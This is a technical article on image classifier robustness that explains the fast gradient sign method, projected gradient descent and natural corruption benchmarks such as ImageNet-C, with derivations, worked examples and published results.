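# Fast gradient sign attacks and natural corruptions as tests of image classifier robustness

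## Two meanings of robustness for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robustness is, loosely, its ability to keep giving the right answer when the picture changes in ways that should make no difference. Researchers measure this in two main ways. One is to attack the classifier by searching for a small change to the picture that misleads that particular network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple and well-known attack, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's error. The other is to degrade pictures with noise, blur, fog or compression, without regard to the network being tested, and count the mistakes. ImageNet-C, a public collection of photographs degraded in this way, is a standard test.

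A network can score close to 100% on noisy pictures and 0% under adversarial attack, because the two tests measure different kinds of robustness.

### Images, loss and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey-scale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a vector of $hw$ intensities, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image needs $3hw$ numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes that many robustness experiments use, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. To alter the image is to move the point. (When researchers speak of changing "a pixel" by some amount, they usually mean one of these 3,072 values.)

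The network turns such a point into a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss is a number that measures how bad this output is, given the correct label. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the loss as $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the image and $y$ is the correct label.

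A gradient lists how fast a function rises as each of its inputs increases. The loss $J$ depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the image $x$, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training holds the images fixed and uses $\nabla_\theta J$ to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and uses $\nabla_x J$ to change the image in a direction that raises the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\nabla_x J$ has 3,072 entries, and a positive entry means that slightly increasing the corresponding pixel value would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes both gradients efficiently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combines them in what is now the usual form of adversarial training, in which an inner search finds the image change that raises the loss most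 and an outer search finds weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

The input gradient is easiest to understand in a very simple classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "seven" if the total is positive and "three" if it is negative. With the usual loss for such a model, the input gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a single number, whose sign depends on the correct answer. Anyone who knows the weights therefore knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. In a deep network, the input gradient differs from image to image and changes as the image is altered, so it is a reliable guide only for small changes.

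### How large a change, and how much access

Calling a change small requires a measure of size. If $\delta$ is the list of differences between the altered image and the original, the two usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. They can rank two alterations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.72. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, makes both norms equal 1.

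An attack works within a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel may change. Researchers usually state it in 255ths, because most image files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 thus allows eight steps of brightness either way, about 3% of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L∞ norm because an 8-bit file discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change that stays below this limit at every pixel. That argument covers only budgets below 1/255, though, and 8/255 is well above that. The case for larger budgets rests on the looser idea that people barely notice the change, but Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance of this type matches human perception perfectly. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large change by either norm, though few people would see it.

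Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker can observe the network's weights, its gradients and the intermediate values it computes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. The basic form of FGSM is a white-box attack because it needs $\nabla_x J$. But keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. For this reason, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also tests transfer between models.

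Images made to fool one network fool others at varying rates. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after tiny, deliberately chosen changes. They made a set that fooled a small digit-recognition network every time and a slightly larger network of the same type 6.6% of the time. Images made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Producing a corruption such as fog or sensor noise requires no access to the classifier.

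### The error set and the two definitions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness using the same error set $E$, which contains all the points in image space that the classifier gets wrong. They assume that an altered image keeps the correct label of the original. This is safe for a change of a few 255ths of the pixel range, but less safe for dense fog, which can hide the object completely and make it hard to count a mistake against the classifier.

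Let $p$ be the distribution of clean images and $q$ the distribution of corrupted ones, for instance clean images with random noise added. Corruption robustness is the probability that a random corrupted image falls outside the error set:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}[x \notin E].$$

For adversarial robustness, let $d(x, E)$ be the distance from an image to the nearest error, in whichever norm the tester has chosen. It is the probability that a random clean image has no error within distance ε:

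$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[d(x, E) > \varepsilon].$$

Corruption robustness depends on how often corrupted images land in the error set $E$, while adversarial robustness depends on how close $E$ is to the original images. An image that the classifier already gets wrong is at distance zero from $E$ and counts as a failure at any ε, so adversarial robustness can never exceed accuracy on clean images. Raising ε cannot increase it. For corruption robustness, $q$ sets both the type and the strength of the corruption, so there is no separate ε, and changing $q$ will generally change the score.

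Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who built ImageNet-C, draw the same contrast as one between average-case and worst-case performance. Their formula for the worst case differs in a detail that is easy to miss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $b$ is a small budget and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels. The minimum stands outside the probability. Read literally, the attacker must pick a single pattern $\delta$ and add it to every image, which is a much harder task than finding a separate change for each one, so for the same budget the resulting score can only be equal or higher. FGSM and its successors normally compute a new change for every image, and the definition by Ford and colleagues fits that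 practice.

The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose a network correctly classifies all 1,000 images in a test set, and we make 100 noisy copies of each. If it misclassifies exactly one copy of each image, it is right on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, so its corruption robustness for this noise is 99%. But if it also misclassifies at least one point within ε of each original, its adversarial robustness is 0%.

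A network can have high corruption robustness and low adversarial robustness. An image fails the adversarial test if even one point within ε of it, the largest perturbation allowed, is misclassified, however unlikely random noise is to land on that point. If the network misclassified one noisy copy in a million, its corruption robustness would be 99.9999%, but its adversarial robustness could still be 0%. Noise can also move an image much further than ε, so the misclassified noisy copies may lie outside the range the adversarial test covers.

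Real networks come close to this. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a widely used network design, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It classified 94.85% of clean test images correctly. They then added uniform random noise of at most 0.03 per value, a little under 8/255, to those correctly classified images, and the network kept the correct answer 97.64% of the time on average. For 89.82% of those images, at least 99% of the noisy versions stayed correct, as in the made-up case. Its accuracy was 0% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps within the budget. The noise figures exclude images that the network misclassified from the start, while the attack figure includes them, but the gap is so wide that this difference hardly matters.

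Szegedy and colleagues found this pattern in the earliest work on the subject. One of their digit networks made no errors on its training images after they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it misclassified all of them after smaller adversarial changes, averaging 0.058 per pixel. They described the errors as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

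Corruption robustness is also easier to measure than adversarial robustness, since it needs only a large enough sample of corrupted images. Computing the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable for large networks, so testers run an attack and see whether it succeeds. A success proves that an error lies within the attack's budget, but a failure may only mean that the attack was too weak. The score under attack is therefore an upper limit on adversarial robustness. The ResNet-18's score of 0% is exact for that attack's budget, because robustness cannot be lower than 0%.

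Some researchers want a measure between these extremes. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues ask for robustness to most changes within the budget instead of all of them, arguing that guarding against the worst case can reduce ordinary accuracy too much. The noise figures from Zhang and colleagues are measurements of this type, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats adversarial robustness as the far end of a scale that starts from average performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level. This argument is reasonable for a camera in poor light but weaker for an attacker, who searches for the one change that works instead of drawing changes at random.

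### One word for both

Szegedy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a good network should be expected to be "robust to small perturbations", and showed that theirs were not. Work on attacks and defences grew quickly, and by 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that papers often used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably. They noted that speech recognition researchers, by contrast, worried mainly about street noise, background chatter and wind, which are always present, and less about deliberately constructed sounds. ImageNet-C applied this older concern about common noise to photographs.

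The word "robustness" still has no settled meaning. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) found it applied even to plain accuracy on unseen test images, and found clear formal definitions only in the adversarial literature. The review proposes treating a corrupted image as a rare product of the ordinary process that generates images, such as a photo of snow on a street sign in Florida, and an attack as direct interference with the finished image. The ambiguity now has legal consequences too, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), gives neither metrics nor thresholds. That paper proposes that every claim of robustness state which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes.

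Researchers disagree about whether the two definitions describe different properties of a network. Ford and colleagues think that researchers who study attacks and those who study corruptions are working on essentially the same problem, since both are trying to shrink or push back the same error set. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) argues for a clear distinction, citing evidence that the two target different properties and that gains in one need not carry over to the other. On the first view, a network that scores 99% in noise and 0% under attack may have only ordinary errors, which an attack finds and noise mostly misses. On the second, the 0% indicates a separate weakness, which might remain even if performance in noise improved.

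## How the fast gradient sign method alters an image

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in 2013 with a slow, general-purpose optimiser, which had to solve a separate problem for every image. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

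where $m$ is the number of pixel values. This is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised $c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$ instead, a sum that grows with the size of the change and shrinks as the network gives $l$ a higher probability. Their solver, L-BFGS, computes many gradients for each value of the constant $c$, and they had to search over $c$ as well. The changes it found were tiny. AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs, labelled randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

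Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train networks on adversarial images, which requires new ones at every training step. L-BFGS took too much computation for that, so they developed a faster method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes an adversarial image from a single gradient.

### Deriving the step

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is almost linear. Write $g=\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change $\eta$,

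$$J(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\;\approx\; J(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i .$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below ε. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, and so does the sum, which means that the attacker can solve the problem one pixel at a time. The product $g_i\eta_i$ can never exceed $\varepsilon|g_i|$. It reaches that value when $\eta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $g_i$. The best change is therefore

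$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g),\qquad x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves exactly as far as a pixel with a large one. Under an L∞ limit there is no reason to hold it back, because moving one pixel uses up none of the allowance of another.

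### The algorithm, and three details that change the score

In practice the attack runs as follows.

1. Convert the image to the units the network expects, and express ε in the same units.
2. Run the network and compute the loss for the chosen label.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.
4. Replace each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 according to its sign (or by 0 if it is exactly zero).
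5. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
6. Clip any value that has left the valid pixel range, and classify the new image.

The units of ε cause confusion because many networks rescale their inputs. An ε of 0.1 may mean a tenth of the pixel range in one paper and something quite different in another.

Clipping matters most for images with many pure black or pure white pixels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the rule for pixels between 0 and 255, where $X$ is the original value and $X'$ the altered one:

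$$\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\{X'\}=\min\big\{255,\;X+\varepsilon,\;\max\{0,\;X-\varepsilon,\;X'\}\big\}.$$

A single FGSM step never moves a pixel by more than ε, so clipping only changes pixels that would fall below 0 or rise above 255. If the step would darken a pixel that is already black, clipping cancels the change. The original FGSM formula has no clipping step, and attacks with and without clipping can differ noticeably on black-and-white digits.

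FGSM usually computes the gradient using the image's correct label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends using the network's own prediction instead, because a network trained on FGSM images made with the correct label can learn to infer that label from the pattern of the attack. If the network already misclassifies an image, an attack using the correct label makes the error worse, while one using the predicted label pushes the image away from the wrong answer and may happen to correct it.

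### A worked example with four pixels

A four-pixel version of the linear classifier described earlier computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 0.9$. A positive score means "seven", and the probability the classifier assigns to "seven" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The example image is a seven.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
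| Gradient of the loss | −0.76 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 0.76 |
| Change at ε = 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Altered value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The original score is $1.2-0.3+1.5-1.0-0.9=0.5$, which gives "seven" a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. For a seven, the gradient of the loss is the weights multiplied by −0.38, where 0.38 is the probability of "three". After the attack, the score is $1.0-0.4+1.2-1.2-0.9=-0.3$. The probability of "seven" drops to 43%, the loss rises to 0.85, and the classifier labels the image "three". The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1\times 8=0.8$, so any ε above 0.0625 would have changed the label.

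The linear approximation predicted a rise in loss of 0.30, but the actual rise was 0.38 because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. This error does not affect the attack on a linear classifier. The loss rises whenever the score falls, and no other change within the budget lowers the score further, so FGSM finds the worst case exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so FGSM may not find the worst case.

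### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier like the one above. They trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also attacked a shallow softmax classifier, which extends the linear model to all ten digits, and maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

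| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network made fewer errors than the softmax classifier but was much more confident in them.

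These values of ε are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, or about 64/255, and anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with such shifts, as human readers do. The CIFAR-10 value is harder to compare because their preprocessing left the pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. An ε of 0.1 is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation and has no simple equivalent in 255ths.

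Their best-known example used a far smaller change, ε = 0.007, to turn a photograph of a panda into an image that GoogLeNet, a deep network for ImageNet, classified as a gibbon. In GoogLeNet's input units, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. This example therefore fits their argument from 8-bit files, unlike the MNIST attacks. But a single image doesn't show how often such a small change succeeds.

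### Variants

FGSM moves the image away from one answer without choosing another. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them close relatives, and the result may be as dull as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. A targeted attack picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for it, which reverses the sign of the step:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

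The target can be a random class, but Kurakin and colleagues preferred the class the network gives the lowest probability, $y_{LL}=\arg\min_y p(y\mid x)$, because this tends to produce more serious mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. Targeting this class also doesn't require the correct label.

If the budget limits the L2 norm instead, the best step follows the gradient itself:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\|_2}.$$

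In the four-pixel example, the FGSM change has a Euclidean length of 0.2. An L2 step of the same length changes the pixels by −0.094, +0.047, −0.141 and +0.094. It lowers the score by 0.85, compared with 0.80 for FGSM, but changes the third pixel by more than the L∞ limit of 0.1.

A random start first shifts the image to a random point within the budget and computes the gradient there:

$$x_0=x+u,\quad u_i\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_0+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_0,y))\big\},$$

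where $\alpha$ is the step size. This helps when the gradient at the original image happens to be a poor guide to its surroundings. Repeating the step gives PGD.

### Larger steps on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and reported that FGSM caused errors on about 63% to 69% of ImageNet images for ε between 2/255 and 32/255. They also reported accuracy at separate values of ε for two ordinarily trained copies of the network, one of them tested at an earlier stage of training. The table shows these accuracies as error rates.

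| Attack | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (earlier in training) | 23.2% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 21.6% | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

A perturbation of ε = 2/255 does almost all the damage. Raising ε from 2/255 to 16/255 added only four percentage points to the FGSM error, and the step towards the least likely class fooled the network slightly less often at 16/255 than at 8/255. If the loss rose linearly with ε, larger steps would do much more harm. The gradient at the original image probably soon stops pointing towards further errors. Such errors do exist, since an iterated version of the least-likely-class attack fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

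In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested larger values of ε. Accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level until ε = 32/255, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255. They point out that at 128/255 the attack has destroyed the content of the picture, so people cannot recognise it either.

### Does near-linearity cause the vulnerability?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they are too linear. Others had blamed extreme nonlinearity, based on Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial images to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the real numbers never hits even though they lie arbitrarily close to every point. In a linear classifier with $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which is $0.1\times2\times4=0.8$ in the four-pixel example. With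 784 pixels and the same average weight, an ε of about 0.0005 would shift the score just as far, because many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so an attack that works on a linear model should work on them too.

The success of FGSM is some evidence for this. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit. The network's class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, so they do not seem confined to isolated points. They then attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on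 clean images. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deep ones that resisted the attack failed even on the training set.

On the linear account, one image fools several networks because they have all learned something close to the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An RBF network matched the maxout network's wrong answer 54.3% of the time when both erred. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear account leaves some shared mistakes unexplained. In their tests, averaging the outputs of twelve networks still left an error rate of 91.1%, so the errors do not come from the quirks of single networks. Learning to model the digits themselves did not prevent the errors either, as a classifier that had done so still had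 an error rate of 97.5%.

The argument from the number of pixels has a gap, though. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that adding pixels increases the classifier's ordinary score as well as the attacker's effect on it, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added some noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. To fool 99% of the test digits, they needed a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the pixels, that comes to about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. More than fifty times as many pixels had made the classifier no easier to fool. (Enlarging a digit mostly repeats information that was already there, so the test says less about extra pixels that carry new detail.)

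They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and an attack on it turned the right half from black to white, which changes the image's true class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce the vulnerability, and the data or the training must also contribute.

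### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin slice of image space. Suppose each image has two values, and the two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A classifier with weights (1, 0) separates them, and FGSM needs an ε of more than 1 to fool it. A classifier with weights (1, 10) separates them just as well, because the second value is always zero in the data. But its boundary is tilted and passes very close to both points, so an ε of 0.1 is enough to fool it.

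Tilting the boundary barely reduces accuracy as long as the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. In one calculation, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across it, and turning the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. On the 3s and 7s, strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) held this angle to about 4 degrees. With very weak regularisation, the angle reached about 83 degrees, the classifier overfitted its training images, and much smaller changes could fool it. Those changes looked like fine random noise, as they do in attacks on GoogLeNet, whereas the changes that fool a well-regularised linear classifier roughly resemble an average 3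 minus an average 7. They suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar, nonlinear way, but they tested only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that deep networks also have this tilt and that training on attacked images removes it.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

On the overfitting account, the directions that an attack exploits are useless for classifying new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that they are useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and for two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ they call it useful if it correlates with the label:

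$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0 .$$

A feature can easily pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a measurement might average +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and be normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would identify the class correctly about 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.2 would make a typical member of one class look like a typical member of the other. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn such a feature if it finds one.

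To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it a new, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout, with a dog marked "cat", for example. Yet networks trained on this set classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%, against 96.6% with normal training. The alterations therefore contained information about the real classes and were not just meaningless quirks of one network.

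A little of this accuracy could come from traces of the visible object added by the alteration. A stricter version rules that out by basing each new label on the old one, for example by labeling every dog "cat". Networks that relied on the visible content would then consistently give wrong answers, but the networks still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that many adversarial changes carry information about the class, and pure overfitting cannot explain it. The result fits the linear account better, since a nearly linear network could well add up many weak, fragile cues. It is also compatible with the tilting account, to the extent that the boundary leans towards directions in which the data vary little but differ between the classes. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause, and they cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples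 from which a network cannot learn to classify.

How useful these features are depends on the method of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of images with only the fragile features of a classifier and another with only the robust ones. They trained several kinds of network on each set and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training with labels gave a ratio of 0.645 for the fragile features and 0.880 for the robust ones. For diffusion models, which learn without labels by removing noise from images, the ratios were 0.141 and 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. But they extracted those features from classifiers trained with labels, which gave such classifiers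 an advantage in the comparison. The fragile features are still useful to the networks in the FGSM experiments above, which also learned from labels.

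## Why surviving the attack is weak evidence of robustness

A successful attack proves that an error exists within ε, but a failed attack may have been too weak to find one. FGSM tests only one of the enormous number of altered images within ε, so its failure on a deep network is very weak evidence of robustness.

Write $R(\varepsilon)$ for adversarial robustness and $\mathrm{acc}_A(\varepsilon)$ for the network's accuracy on images that an attack $A$ has altered. Then

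$$R(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\min_A\;\mathrm{acc}_A(\varepsilon).$$

An accuracy of 80% under FGSM is therefore compatible with any robustness from 0% to 80%. Further attacks can lower this upper bound but never raise it. The bound is tightest if the tester runs several attacks on every image and counts the image as a failure when any attack succeeds.

### How a full step can jump over an error

A one-dimensional example shows how FGSM can miss an error that lies close by. Suppose an image can change in only one direction, and let $t$ be the size of the change in 255ths of the pixel range. The network's margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so the network is right when the margin is positive. Let the margin be

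$$m(t)=\frac{(t-4)^2}{8}-1 .$$

| Change $t$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

At the original image the loss rises with $t$, so FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves to $t=8$. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.46 there, but the actual loss is 0.31, the same as at the start, and the network classifies the image correctly. An attack that moves in steps of 2 finds an error immediately.

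FGSM with a budget of only 2/255 would also have found it. In this example the classifier scores higher at the larger budget. True adversarial robustness cannot increase with the budget, because any change that fits within 2/255 also fits within 8/255. If measured accuracy rises as ε grows, the attack is failing. The ordinary Inception v3 network described earlier was a mild case, since a step towards the least likely class fooled it slightly less often at 16/255 than at 8/255.

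### Projected gradient descent

For an L∞ budget, projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step attack introduced earlier, runs as follows.

1. Set the change $\delta_0$ to zero, or to a random value between −ε and ε at every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image $x+\delta_k$.
3. Move every pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and clip pixels that have left the valid range.
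5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, $N$.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run produces an error.

Apart from the clipping to valid pixel values, each round computes

$$\delta_{k+1}=\max\Big(-\varepsilon,\;\min\big(\varepsilon,\;\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x+\delta_k,y))\big)\Big).$$

The cutting-back in step 4 is the projection that gives the method its name. Kurakin and colleagues used an early version without random starts. It moved each pixel by 1/255 per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8/255. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, credit *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with adding random restarts and using the stronger attack in training.

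The strength of a PGD attack depends on its settings. A pixel that starts at −ε has to move 2ε to reach +ε, so the number of steps times the step size, $N\alpha$, should be at least 2ε. Wong and colleagues tested their networks with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten random starts, which requires 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

The extra work makes a large difference even on an undefended network. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and attacked it both ways, with ε expressed as a fraction of the pixel range.

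| Accuracy | Clean | ε = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 98.63% | 97.58% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

FGSM and PGD give similar results when the perturbation budget ε is tiny, where the linear approximation is good, and again when it is so large that almost nothing survives. In between, FGSM makes the network look more robust than it is. At ε = 0.15, at least 27.7% of the test digits survived FGSM but not PGD, which is nearly half of those that survived FGSM.

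The PGD accuracy figures are also upper bounds. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, but at ε = 0.15 a pixel may need to move 0.3, so a longer attack might find more errors. Repeating the attack from five sets of random starts gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, which shows that the measurement is repeatable but not that the attack is strong.

Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding the attacked digits to 16 shades of grey before classifying them. Accuracy at ε = 0.15 rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had used PGD to generate those images against the network without rounding. An attacker who knew about the defence would search for changes that survive rounding, so 46.56% is a much looser upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack than 32.47%. They meant the experiment as an illustration and do not claim that rounding protects a network.

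### Training on FGSM images

The gap between FGSM and PGD grows much wider when a network has trained on FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this kind of adversarial training in 2014. They minimised the average of the loss on a clean image and the loss on its attacked version,

$$\tfrac12\,J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,J\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big),$$

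and made new attacked images throughout training, so that the attack kept pace with the network. The method slightly improved a maxout network on ordinary MNIST digits, lowering its error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, the error rate of such networks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

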